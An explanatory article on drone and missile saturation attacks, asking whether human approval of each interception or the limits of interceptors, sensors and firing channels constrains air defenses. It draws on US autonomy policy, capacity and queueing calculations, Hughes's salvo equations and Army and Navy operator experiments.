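# Saturation attacks by drones and missiles, and whether people can still approve each interception

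## What is a saturation attack, and what does approving an interception involve?

In a saturation attack, more weapons arrive in a short time than some part of the defense can handle. Any of several parts can be the limit, since a radar can track only so many objects at once, a launcher holds a fixed number of interceptors, and a crew can judge only so many targets in a minute. The number of weapons needed depends on the defense. A dozen missiles may be enough against a lone warship but far too few against a fleet.

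Navies planned for saturation by missiles during the Cold War, but missiles are expensive. Drones that cost about as much as a car can now do part of the same job. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* includes an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that salvos of these drones serve as much to saturate a defense as to hit targets. They clutter radar screens and force commanders to decide where to use their better missiles.

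A salvo is a group of weapons timed to arrive close together. A raid is the whole attack, which may last all night and contain several salvos or a long, sparse stream of weapons. The total number of weapons is therefore of little use for judging saturation unless the timing is also known. Russia sent 1,560 drones at Ukraine over 36 hours in May 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026). Spread evenly, that is about 43 an hour across a large country, which seems too few to saturate its defences. But if sixty of them converge on one city within ten minutes, the crews there face a new one every ten seconds on average.

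### Raids and swarms

Strictly, a swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, though journalists often use the word for any large group of drones. Experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, set the minimum at three drones acting autonomously together, and they distinguished such groups from swarms "in number only".

Most mass drone attacks belong with the latter. Before launch, a crew programs the Iranian-designed Shahed drone with a list of waypoints, each with a latitude, longitude and altitude. According to Scientific American, the drone generally cannot report back or receive a new route. Even a hundred in the air together have essentially no contact with one another. By contrast, four guided bombs dropped together in a 2021 US Air Force trial coordinated their attack by exchanging data and dividing the targets among themselves, though four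 bombs are too few to saturate most defences.

Some weapons fall between these cases. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's Ground Forces, told Ukrainska Pravda that about 30% of Russian drones can now take remote commands, with the drones relaying the radio signal to one another. A person still picks the route, so this is longer-range remote control rather than a swarm. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, uses the label "single operator, multi-platform" when one person directs many drones through planning software. Robert Tollast, who wrote it, judges that real swarms have not appeared on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. The Cipher Brief cites a Wall Street Journal report that Ukrainian units had used swarm software more than 100 times, but with only three to eight drones at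 a time.

The distinction matters to the defender because a drone on a preset route keeps to it whatever happens to the other drones, so a crew that has worked out the route can wait underneath. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that a swarm might instead find the air defenses, send a few drones to draw their fire, and push the rest through the gap.

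### The attacking weapons

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes on it. The Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2, is propeller-driven, 3.5 meters long and made mostly of foam and plywood. The original version carries a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms. Scientific American puts its cost at $20,000 to $50,000. Reported speeds vary. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* gives about 185 km/h, while Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defense technology accelerator, gave Ukrainska Pravda a top speed of 250 km/h for the standard Geran-2.

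Russia has added jet engines to its newer Geran drones. According to Brave1, the Geran-3 flies at up to 370 km/h and the Geran-4 at up to 500 km/h. The Geran-5, which reaches 600 km/h, is close to a small cruise missile. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine reveals Russia's new Geran-5 jet drone capable of 600 km/h* (2026) lists its takeoff weight as 850 kilograms, about four times that of a Shahed-136. At 600 km/h, a drone covers a kilometer in six seconds, compared with about 19 seconds at 185 km/h.

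Flying fast burns more fuel, so over long distances the jets slow to roughly the pace of an ordinary Shahed. Russia therefore often sends them against cities within a few hundred kilometers of the launch site. They may also be expensive. Documents that hackers leaked in 2024 listed the Iranian jet version at $1.4 million apiece, though Russia apparently passed over that offer before building its own. Jets still make up a growing share of the drones Russia launches. *Jet-powered UAVs make up two-thirds of some Russian strike packages* (Rozouvan, 2026) reported a Ukrainian industry estimate of around 15% in June. By mid-August, Ukraine's Air Force was counting up to two-thirds in some strikes, although propeller drones still outnumbered jets overall.

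Decoys look enough like armed drones on radar to draw attention and fire. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia plans to build 60,000 long-range strike drones and 50,000 decoys in 2026. If Russia met that plan and launched everything it built, Ukraine would face about 300 objects on an average day, nearly half of them decoys.

Missiles usually travel faster than drones and cost far more. Scientific American puts the price of a missile with a range like the Shahed's at upward of $1 million. A cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless jet, and most fly low at about 800 to 900 km/h. A ballistic missile climbs on a rocket, then falls towards its target at several times the speed of sound. At sea, attackers also use crewless explosive boats that ram a ship's hull. These are about as fast as speedboats, but they sit low in the water, where waves can hide them until they are near.

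An attacker can combine several of these so that slow drones and fast missiles reach the same place at the same time. The defender then has to sort targets that require different weapons and leave very different amounts of time to respond.

### One interception, step by step

Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, described the process to Euromaidan Press in four steps: detect, identify, decide, engage. A more detailed breakdown has seven steps, and people have a role in each.

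First, a radar, microphone, camera or human observer detects an object. Machines do most of the detection, but people choose where the sensors point and how faint a signal can be and still count. Software then tracks the object by joining successive detections into a line with a course and a speed. An operator may have to correct the track when two drones fly so close together that the software merges them, or when a drone drops behind a hill and the software labels it as new when it reappears.

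Identifying the object as hostile, friendly or civilian is harder. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that friendly aircraft answer with a code. A correct answer is good evidence of a friend, but silence may come from an enemy, an airliner without military equipment, or a friendly aircraft whose transponder has failed. Operators also consider what they know of flight plans, speed, height and origin, and look through a camera if one is in range. Telling similar models apart may require examining the wreckage. Ihor Fedirko, who heads a Ukrainian defense industry association, said in June 2026 that it was difficult to tell which type of jet Geran a drone was unless someone had shot it down.

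The next step is weapon-target assignment, the choice of which defending weapon engages which target. An expensive missile is poor value against a propeller drone, and most of Ukraine's cheap interceptor drones cannot catch a jet. Euromaidan Press describes operators matching weapons to targets within seconds while holding back scarce interceptors for worse threats. Software can propose the match, but the operator may have information that the software lacks, such as that headquarters expects a second wave in an hour.

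Then an authorized person approves the shot. That person may be the gunner, the officer in charge of a battery, or a commander in a distant command post whom the crew has to call. The approver asks whether the identification is good enough, whether a friendly aircraft is near the line of fire, and where the debris will fall. The decision time is the time a person needs to judge one target and approve or refuse fire. It has to fit inside the engagement window, the time during which the target is both identified and within reach of a defending weapon. Saienko warns that for targets flying at 500 to 700 km/h, a delay of several dozen seconds may make interception impossible.

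Firing can take a moment or several minutes. With many missiles, people have no further part soon after launch, and the missile steers itself onto the target at the end of its flight, which engineers call terminal homing. With an interceptor drone, a pilot may fly it most of the way. In the last step, assessment, the crew checks whether the track has vanished, whether a camera shows wreckage, and whether there is time for another shot. A weapon that gets past the whole defense is called a leaker.

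Approval is one of seven steps, and automating the other six does not have to remove it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, makes the same distinction. It allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to find, track and identify potential targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, time the shot and home in, but the operator must still decide which individual targets or specific groups of targets the weapon engages.

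### Four arrangements of human approval

Defenses can place the human decision at different points. The table lists four arrangements that cover the range, alongside the "loop" phrases common in public debate and the categories of the US directive.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Common phrase | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-target approval | Authorizes each interception separately | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
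| Group approval | Authorizes fire at several identified targets with one decision | In the loop | Semi-autonomous, if the group is specific enough |
| Supervised automatic engagement | Sets limits, watches, and can stop the system | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
| Automatic fire without supervision | Switches the system on | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

The match is approximate. The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons. The American categories are based on the operator's role in choosing targets and firing, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. The Pentagon also counts supervised systems as a kind of autonomous weapon, so the last two rows overlap under its definitions.

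If an operator hesitates, looks away or faints, the system does not fire when it needs approval for each interception or for a group of them, but it does fire under supervised automatic engagement. Both arrangements have a person at the console, so saying that "a human is involved" does not distinguish them and describes neither well.

It can be hard to tell which targets a group approval covers. The Department of Defense requires the group to be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, rather than a general class, such as every aircraft of one model. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a commander who approves a formation of tanks as a target, only for the tanks to scatter before the attacking drones arrive, which raises the question of whether the approval still covers each tank. The same problem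 arises in air defense. An officer may approve fire at forty drones on a radar screen, but then ten turn away and a new arrival, perhaps a friendly aircraft, flies in among the rest.

The same weapon can belong in different rows of the table, depending on how the military uses it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone from the American company Anduril. Anduril markets it with an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each engagement. Military orders can require more human control than the software needs, and new orders can relax that requirement without any change to the hardware.

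The US directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, counts the idea that it requires a human in the loop among the myths about the directive. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, but the directive exempts certain supervised systems that intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks". The exemption covers local defense of bases, ships, vehicles or aircraft with people on them, and the systems must target objects rather than people. They still go through ordinary procurement and testing.

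These rules may soon change. A presidential memorandum on June 5, 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), published after that deadline on September 23, still treated the existing senior review as in force.

### Rules of engagement and advance authorization

Rules of engagement are a commander's orders on when and at what a unit may fire. People exercise much of their judgment in air defense when they set these rules, hours or days before any target appears. NATO forces, for instance, use three levels of permission. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defense or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", it may fire at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not identified as friendly, including targets it has not identified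 at all.

U.S. Air Force doctrine includes the right to self-defense in every set of rules, but whether a unit may also fire to defend others depends on special instructions that commanders issue in advance. Gaps in those instructions can leave a crew with a working weapon and no clear permission to use it. In March 2025, more than 100 participants from 30 U.S. agencies played through drone attacks on American military sites. The Cipher Brief reports that one of their main concerns was the lack of clear rules of engagement across nearly 500 installations.

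Advance authorization can speed up a defense without removing people from it. Suppose a commander orders that between dusk and dawn a gun crew may fire at any propeller drone below 1,000 meters in a certain sector, where no friendly aircraft will fly. The crew no longer calls headquarters for each shot, but it still looks at each target and decides whether to fire. Approval has moved down the chain of command, but people still approve each target. If engineers instead program the same sector, height and hours into a machine that fires by itself, the order sets the limits of supervised automatic engagement, and nobody judges the individual target unless a supervisor steps in.

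When a saturation attack breaks through a defense, is it because people can't approve interceptions fast enough, or because the interceptors, sensors or crews reach their limits first? If approval is too slow, can people keep control by approving groups of targets and setting limits in advance, or do they lose it once they stop approving each target?

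## When does the human decision become the limit on a defense?

The argument for letting air defenses fire without approval of each shot has four premises.

1. An attacker can bring more weapons into the engagement window at once than the people on duty can judge one by one.
2. The sensors, launchers and interceptors could deal with more of those weapons than the people can approve.
3. Extra staff, better displays and similar measures cannot close that gap while a person still approves each target.
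4. A machine that fires within limits set beforehand would stop some of the extra weapons, and its mistakes would do less harm than those weapons would have done.

The conclusion is that a defender facing such attacks should let the machine fire without waiting for a person to approve each interception. This follows only if all four premises are true. For instance, if the launchers run out of interceptors before the officer falls behind on approvals, faster decisions only empty the launchers sooner.

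Advocates mostly point to the number and speed of the attackers. The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?* quotes General John Murray, then head of US Army Futures Command, on small armed drones that fly in formation and stay in contact: "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that." But Murray wanted people to keep any decision that involves a human life, and asked only whether a machine might choose the weapons to use against small drones with nobody aboard.

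Colonel Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for defense against small drones, made a similar point in February 2021. Against hundreds or thousands of drones, he wanted a system that either gives the operator firing solutions as fast as possible or acts within set parameters. Only the second option removes human approval of each interception. According to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021), Pelini also told reporters that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong" about that, and Horowitz counts the same misreading of the US directive among the myths.

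Casey (2025), a US Army major, writes in *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy* that even highly proficient tank crews would struggle to use the remotely controlled machine guns already on Army vehicles against dozens of drones. He wants software to find the drones and fire on them while soldiers supervise. In the imagined attack that opens his article, a sergeant has an override button but has barely worked out that the drones are in the wrong place to be friendly when the software classes them as a threat and the gun fires.

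Casey's crews, though, are short of time partly because one gunner has to detect and identify each target, decide whether to fire, and shoot. Reporting a single target on the vehicle's computer also takes minutes of typing. Software that did the reporting and aiming would save much of that time, even if the gunner still approved each target.

The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues that requiring a person to approve every interception in a saturation attack can lead to more civilian and military deaths than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second. It gives no casualty figures for either approach, so its claim is a judgment about what would probably happen.

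The premise that the rest of the defense has capacity to spare gets the least attention, and some remarks by advocates of autonomy count against it. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, wants a system that identifies a threat and selects the interceptor by itself. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* (2025) reports that US forces were handling the current volume of attacks, though increasingly with expensive missiles. Gainey expected swarms to overwhelm the defenses soon, but he thought adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than autonomy.

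*Countering the Swarm* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, recommends using artificial intelligence to speed up identification and engagement, and building large stockpiles of short-range interceptors. A military may well need both, but in a given attack either slow identification and engagement or a lack of interceptors will usually limit the defense first.

### Three limits on a defense

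A simple calculation shows which shortage comes first. The number of targets that a defense can handle is at most the smallest of these quantities:

- approvers × window ÷ decision time
- firing channels × window ÷ time per engagement
- interceptors ready

A firing channel is the equipment or person that one engagement occupies until it ends, such as a radar that can guide only one missile at a time or a pilot who can fly only one interceptor drone.

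Suppose a hypothetical battery covers 15 kilometers of a drone's path. One officer takes 20 seconds to approve each target, and each of the two firing channels takes 30 seconds per engagement. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers 50 meters a second, so it crosses the coverage in 300 seconds. In that time the officer can approve 300 ÷ 20 = 15 targets and the channels can engage 2 × 300 ÷ 30 = 20. The battery has only 12 interceptors ready, so the limit is the number of interceptors.

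At 500 km/h the drone crosses in 108 seconds. The officer now becomes the limit, because he or she can judge only five targets, while the channels can engage seven and 12 interceptors are still available. The table shows the same calculation for some of the speeds Brave1 gives for Russia's Geran drones, with fractions rounded down.

| Drone speed | Window | Officer can judge | Channels can engage | Interceptors ready | Limit |
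|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 km/h | 300 s | 15 | 20 | 12 | Interceptors |
| 250 km/h | 216 s | 10 | 14 | 12 | Officer |
| 370 km/h | 145 s | 7 | 9 | 12 | Officer |
| 500 km/h | 108 s | 5 | 7 | 12 | Officer |
| 600 km/h | 90 s | 4 | 6 | 12 | Officer |

The changeover comes at about 225 km/h, but this figure depends entirely on the assumed numbers. If the officer took 10 seconds to decide, the officer would not be the limit at any speed in the table.

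Faster drones shorten the window for the officer and the firing channels in the same proportion, so speed alone does not make the officer slower than the equipment. At any speed, the officer handles three targets a minute and the channels handle four. If the battery had a single channel, which handles two a minute, the officer would never be the limit. Speed matters because the stock of interceptors stays the same when the window shrinks. The battery has time to use up that stock against slow drones, but when the drones are too fast for that, the slower of the officer and the firing equipment sets the limit.

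Automating approval has a limited benefit in this example. At 500 km/h, removing the approval step raises the ceiling from five targets to seven, where the number of channels becomes the limit. Adding a second officer would have the same effect. At 180 km/h neither change helps, but three more interceptors would raise the ceiling from 12 to 15.

The formula overestimates the defense in some respects. It assumes that approval and firing can each use the whole window, but a target approved in the last few seconds leaves no time for the interceptor to arrive. Suppose all the drones enter the coverage together at 500 km/h. The officer approves the first after 20 seconds, the second after 40 and the third after 60, and the battery completes those three interceptions. It would complete the fourth after 110 seconds, two seconds too late. Without the approval step, each channel would have time for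 three full engagements, or six in all. By this count, approval halves the number of interceptions, which is a stronger case for automation than the rounded ceilings give. At 180 km/h, the same count still gives 12 interceptions with or without the officer.

The formula also assumes that every shot hits. If each target takes two interceptors on average, the 12 are enough for only six targets, and the battery is more likely to run out of interceptors before the officer runs out of time.

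Human review can save interceptors when an attack includes decoys, because a refusal takes up the officer's time but uses no interceptor. If 15 slow drones arrive and the officer can recognize seven of them as decoys on camera, the officer spends 300 seconds judging all 15 and the battery fires at eight, which leaves four interceptors for the next attack. A machine that fired at everything would run out with three targets still in the air. If the officer can't tell a decoy from an armed drone, the 20 seconds spent on each target save no interceptors. Software might learn to recognize decoys too, so the saving comes from identifying them, whether a person or a machine does it.

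Some new equipment makes human approval more likely to be the limit. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* describes an interceptor drone announced by Ukraine's defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that automates 95% of the interception process. The operator still picks the target and orders the strike, but no longer has to fly the drone, so one operator can run several interceptions at once. In the formula, this adds firing channels without changing the decision time. High-power microwave weapons, which CNAS considers the most capable technology against swarms, need no interceptors. An army that bought enough of both to fix its shortages of firing channels and interceptors could then be limited by how fast its officers approve interceptions.

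In simulations, too, what limits a defense depends on the circumstances. *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports 100 trials for each combination of defensive software and conditions, with the conditions chosen so that different factors would limit the defense. When sensors and interceptors had plenty of opportunities, the choice of which attacker to engage could change how many got through. The paper calls one such setting "decision-limited", but an algorithm makes the decisions there, so poor decisions can limit a defense even when no person is slow.

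### Why bunching matters more than the size of a raid

The calculation above treats the attackers as one group that enters the coverage together. For a steady stream, the condition for keeping up is:

arrival rate × decision time < number of approvers

The left-hand side is the average number of officers the stream keeps busy. One officer who takes 20 seconds for each decision can keep up only if fewer than three drones arrive per minute. At four per minute, the backlog grows by one drone every minute. If those drones fly at 500 km/h and the officer takes them in order, after about five minutes new arrivals start to leave the window before the officer reaches them.

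Meeting the condition is not enough if the drones arrive irregularly, because an officer who is nearly always busy has no slack when two or three come close together. For random arrivals and a fixed decision time, queueing theory gives the average wait before a decision begins:

average wait = load × decision time ÷ (2 × (1 − load))

The load is the share of time the officer is busy. The average wait is 10 seconds at a load of 50% and 90 seconds at a load of 90%, which is 2.7 drones a minute. At the higher load, the wait and the decision together take 110 seconds, slightly longer than a 500 km/h drone spends in the coverage. An officer who decides faster than drones arrive on average would therefore still be too late for many of the targets.

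A salvo, the extreme form of irregular arrival, can overwhelm an officer who could judge more drones if they came evenly. At 20 seconds per decision, the 43 drones an hour of Russia's May 2026 raid would take about 14 minutes of decisions per hour. If they had come evenly past a single screen, one officer could in principle have judged them all, given relief and sleep. But when 12 jet drones reach the invented battery together at 500 km/h, its officer can judge fewer than half of them in time.

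Interceptors not fired in one hour can be fired in the next, but an officer's unused time before a salvo is not available during it. The total size of a raid therefore mainly strains the stock of interceptors, while the number of weapons that arrive within one window strains the people and the firing channels. The attacker can to some extent choose which to strain, by sending a long, thin stream of cheap drones to use up interceptors or a tight salvo that leaves the officer too little time.

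The number of approvers also depends on which level of command approves shots. If every crew approves its own, at least ten people can approve shots against a raid spread over ten districts. If all ten crews must call one headquarters, their requests wait in a single queue, and the decision time includes the call there and back.

sUAS News' *How Ukraine Hacked Air Defense* (2026), by Stanislav Gryshyn, describes the inherited Soviet system Ukraine was using when the full-scale war began. Radar data went up to a command center, a colonel considered it, and an order came back down. By the time a missile crew had permission to fire, its target was often gone. In early 2022, Russian jamming and the number of incoming weapons overwhelmed the system, and units waited for radio calls that never came. Captains and majors stopped waiting for permission and took data wherever they could find it, including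 from civilian flight-tracking apps.

This is good evidence that approval can be the limit, but part of the trouble was the radio link. Even a colonel who decided instantly could not have reached a unit whose radio was jammed. The officers responded by moving the decision to people closer to the launcher.

### Hughes's salvo equations

Naval analysts modeled saturation mathematically long before cheap drones appeared. *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat* (Hughes, 1992) presents a pair of equations for two groups of warships firing missiles at each other. Captain Wayne Hughes, of the US Naval Postgraduate School, first developed the idea in a 1986 book on fleet tactics.

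ΔA = (βB − a₃A) ÷ a₁

ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁

A and B are the numbers of ships on each side, and ΔA is the number of A's ships that one salvo from B puts out of action. Each ship in B fires β well-aimed missiles. Each ship in A can destroy a₃ of them, and it takes a₁ hits to put one of A's ships out of action. The equation for ΔB is the same with the sides exchanged. If the defense can destroy more missiles than arrive, the loss is zero.

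Suppose A has two ships. Each can destroy eight missiles, and two hits put it out of action. Together they can stop a salvo of 16. A salvo of 18 scores two hits and puts one ship out of action, and a salvo of 20 puts out both. The last four missiles do all the damage because Hughes assumes that the defense stops every missile until it is saturated, and that every accurate missile hits after that. The sharp threshold is a simplification, since real defenses let some weapons through much earlier, but it explains why an attacker would rather send 20 missiles together than ten on each of two days.

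None of the terms in Hughes's equation represents a human decision. Hughes writes that command and control "do not appear in the equation" because they affect many of its terms on both sides. A fuller version multiplies defensive firepower by the defenders' alertness and training, each scored between zero and one. Slow approval could lower the alertness score or a₃, but so could a poor radar or an empty launcher.

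The three limits in the capacity formula are one way to break down a₃ in Hughes's equations. The invented battery would have an a₃ of 12 against drones at 180 km/h and 5 against drones at 500 km/h. The equations would give the same result whether a₃ was 5 because the officer had time for only five decisions or because the launcher held only five interceptors. Anyone who cites the equations to show that people are too slow has already assumed this in choosing the value of a₃.

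Hughes summarizes tests of the equations, but they do not settle the point either. One of his students, Jeffrey Cares, compared the equations with 275 simulated battles involving 1,900 missiles, but ran the wargame in a mode without human players. Another, Thomas Beall, applied simple combat equations to 14 battles from the two world wars. The equations reproduced the results fairly well if Beall supplied what had happened, such as which ships fired, when they opened fire and how often they hit. Hughes concluded that without such inputs no model, however detailed, could predict a battle. The capacity formula likewise cannot predict whether approval will be the limit, but it can help to work out whether it was the limit in a real attack once the times and counts are known.

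### Which leakers count as evidence

A weapon that gets through supports the argument for automation only if sensors had tracked it, it was within reach, a ready interceptor was matched with it, and the crew still did not engage it because no decision came in time. The match must include a free firing channel, because the interceptor cannot be guided without one.

To apply the check, suppose 12 drones reach the invented battery together at 500 km/h. By the ceilings in the table, the officer approves five interceptions, so seven drones get through. The channels could have engaged seven drones, so the wait for approval accounts for only two of the seven leakers. The other five would have got through a fully automatic battery as well.

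In real attacks, many of the drones and missiles that get through defenses were never detected, so slow human approval was not what let them through. Jarrard, a general at US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the American homeland, told a symposium in August 2026 that the command was "ill-equipped right now" to handle a drone swarm. DroneXL (2026) reports that the command lacks both the sensors to find a swarm and the weapons to stop one, and DefenseScoop quotes Jarrard calling detection "the biggest issue". Under those conditions, faster approval would do little to stop a swarm, because operators would often have no target on the screen to approve.

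Other weapons that got through don't count as cases where the human decision was the limit, because the defenders did fire at them. In October 2023, two one-way attack drones flew at al-Asad Airbase in Iraq. According to CNAS, US forces shot down one and damaged the other, which still got through and injured several Americans. An attack by two drones is also hardly a saturation attack.

A drone or missile also does not count as getting through for lack of a decision if an officer chose to hold fire because an airliner was behind the target or a worse threat was expected. The officer made a decision, even if it later turns out to be a bad one. Drones and missiles that get through while a crew waits for a call that headquarters does not make, as Ukrainian crews did in 2022, do count. Those cases still don't show whether the remedy is to automate the decision or to let the crew make it.

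To apply the check, an investigator would need to know when the track appeared, when an interceptor and a channel became free, when the crew asked for approval, and when the target passed out of reach. Published totals of weapons launched and shot down do not include these times.

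## How many interception decisions can an operator make?

The officer in the invented battery took 20 seconds to judge each target. Few public experiments have measured how long such a judgment takes, and the most direct of them are more than forty years old.

### The Army's test of a command post

In 1975 the US Army tested air defense crews in a prototype of the AN/TSQ-73, a command post in a van that directed Hawk and Hercules anti-aircraft missiles. Its software could quickly assign targets to missile units automatically. The Army expected that an officer with enough time would choose better, because an officer could weigh complex information and recognize patterns. It wanted to know how large an attack had to be before the crew should switch to automatic assignment and only monitor it, ready to override. *Analysis of Manual Threat Evaluation and Weapons Assignment (TEWA)* (Jorgensen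 and Strub, 1979) reports the results.

Three officers and six enlisted men, in three crews, had about three weeks to learn the equipment. Each crew then fought simulated raids for two hours a night on six consecutive nights, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. There were three waves of different sizes each hour. An operator at one console identified the aircraft, and an operator at the other assigned each hostile aircraft to one of four, six or eight missile units. The officer stayed behind the two operators in half of the test conditions, and sat at the assignment console and entered the decisions directly in the other half.

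Identification was much easier than in combat. When a simulated message about an aircraft arrived, the aircraft's symbol changed on the screen. The operator selected the symbol and pressed some switches, and the console showed whether the aircraft was friendly or hostile. Operators didn't have to work this out from its speed, height or a missing IFF reply.

Jorgensen and Strub analyzed 383 timed actions, each covering everything the crew did about one hostile aircraft. The crew took an average of 208 seconds to identify the aircraft and assign a missile unit to it, counting from about 24 seconds after the radar first made contact. Identifying a friendly aircraft took 57 seconds on average.

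Assignment times were already rising rapidly in waves of eight aircraft, which Jorgensen and Strub took as a sign of overload. The times peaked at 176 seconds per aircraft in waves of 16, then settled at about 100 seconds in larger waves. But the crews completed a smaller share of engagements in large waves, about 49% in waves of 25 or more compared with about 70% in small and medium waves. The operators may have sped up by taking less care over which unit should engage which aircraft. The completion percentages come from the last two nights only, and they may be somewhat low because the experimenters interrupted the crews with instructions for clearing false tracks off the screen.

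Jorgensen and Strub fitted equations to the average times, in seconds, for a wave of W aircraft:

identification = 60.3 + 2.05W

assignment = 13.23W − 0.012W³ − 29.37

total = 30.93 + 15.28W − 0.012W³

The scanned text of the report has 3.23 in the second equation. The third equation, which is the sum of the other two, shows that the first digit is missing. The equations give these times:

| Aircraft in the wave | Identification | Assignment | Total |
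|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 77 s | 70 s | 147 s |
| 16 | 93 s | 133 s | 226 s |
| 25 | 112 s | 114 s | 225 s |

Each extra aircraft adds about two seconds to the identification time. In small waves it also adds as much as 13 seconds to the assignment time, but in larger waves the cubed term makes the curve fall. The curve flattens the measured peak, which was 176 seconds for 16 aircraft. It is also unusable far outside the tested range, because it gives a negative assignment time for two aircraft or for 33.

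The 208-second figure includes the time each aircraft spent waiting while the operators dealt with others, so using it as the decision time in the capacity formula would be a mistake. Suppose eight aircraft turn hostile together and an operator spends 20 seconds on each. The operator finishes the first after 20 seconds and the last after 160, so the average is 90 seconds, although each decision took only 20. The Army's crews may have decided much faster than their averages suggest.

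Some of the delay came from where the officer worked rather than from judgment. Assignment took an average of 131.4 seconds when the officer directed from behind and 91.6 seconds, about 30% less, when the officer sat at the console, without any automation. Experience may also have shortened assignment times. A crew with over a year's experience on the system took 62.6 seconds to assign a unit, compared with 82.0 seconds for newer crews on matching aircraft. Fatigue could explain part of that gap, because the experienced crew worked only one session. The other crews worked six nights, and their assignment times rose by about 20 seconds a night even as they became faster at identification.

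The test supports the claim that a large wave can overload people who assign weapons by hand. It doesn't show that automatic mode would have done better, because the crews never ran the same raids in that mode. Jorgensen and Strub also couldn't count how often crews engaged friendly aircraft by mistake, because stray instructions, system problems and errors on the simulation tapes made that data unusable. Comparing the harm from slow decisions with the harm from wrong ones would require both the automatic runs and that count.

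### Faster decisions in a simpler task

People can decide much faster if the decision is simple enough. In *Air Defense*, Kelly, Greitzer and Hershman (1981) described a computer game they had built for the US Navy to study overload. The player defends a ship at the center of a simulated radar screen. Every target is hostile and flies straight at the ship at one of three speeds. The radar has a range of 46 miles but the ship's missiles reach only 20, so the player has to decide when to fire at each target, and fires by typing its two-digit number. A missile fired too early falls short, and firing late lets the target come closer.

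The game can present up to 72 targets, but the experiment used no more than 36. Seventeen sailors volunteered. Eight finished the training, which took them nearly three hours on average. Eight others left because of conflicting duties, and one never passed the first level. Five of the trained sailors were available for the final test, which presented 36 targets in just under five minutes, or about one launch decision every eight seconds. The median number of hits on the ship in this test was zero.

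Kelly and colleagues then gave the same five sailors a second job. Through headphones they heard a message every 3.6 seconds and had to write down the number that followed their own call sign. The attack was no heavier than before, but the median number of hits rose from zero to two. The median number of launch commands a player wasted on targets that already had a missile on the way rose from 3.5 to 6.7.

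Seven decisions a minute is probably close to the best case. The players never had to identify anything, choose between weapons or ask a superior, and there were no friendly aircraft they could hit by mistake. The figure also comes from the few players who completed the training. Even so, it shows that having many dots on the screen does not by itself make approval slow.

Valiant Shield 2026, a military exercise, also suggests that talking and listening add to mental workload. Researchers put wrist sensors on battle managers in Guam during simulated attacks on the island, and software estimated their workload from skin conductivity, heart rate variability and other signals. U.S. Pacific Command's *Measuring the Mind of the Warfighter* (2026) reports that workload spiked when people were talking and moving items on the screen while others spoke to them. Captain Brittnie Wedel, who led a team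 during the simulated attacks, said her most stressful moment came when several missiles were inbound and she had to explain the situation to a senior decision-maker who wanted her recommendation.

If explaining the situation to a superior is a large part of the workload, a commander could reduce it without automating the decision to fire, either by letting the battle manager decide or by having someone else brief the superior.

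Sandro Scielzo, who ran the measurements in Guam, also found that team performance improved as the scenarios became harder, even though participants reported a heavier workload. A high workload reading therefore does not prove that a crew is failing. The command's account gives no decision times, but it describes a method that could help explain why some weapons get through. After each exercise, staff could compare the workload record with a timeline of sensor tracks and orders to see whether a key person was overloaded at that moment.

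### The Patriot model and later studies

The Army used a computer model of the person at a Patriot missile console to try to go beyond single experiments. In Patriot's automatic mode, the computer directed most of the engagement, while in semi-automatic mode the operators decided which target to engage and when. Hawley, Howard and Martellaro (1982), in *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators*, wrote that the semi-automatic mode would probably perform worse because of human delays and errors. Army doctrine still required people to take part in every launch decision, because of distrust of automation and concern about hitting friendly aircraft.

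The simulated operator watches the screen, acknowledges alerts, selects the next target in a queue and presses "Engage". For each key press, the model draws a random time from a probability distribution. The first version of the model always follows the sequence of actions its designers judged best, so it doesn't simulate an operator who hesitates over a doubtful target.

The team planned to set those distributions using recordings of 67 people on 48 simulated raids, or 3,216 runs. The recordings showed when each person pressed a key, but not when the alert or target had appeared, so the team could not calculate response times. Replaying every run to recover the missing times would have taken more than 33 days of continuous simulator use. The team looked for a faster method, but then the simulator developed serious hardware faults. The team never scored the runs, and the model had no valid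 human data.

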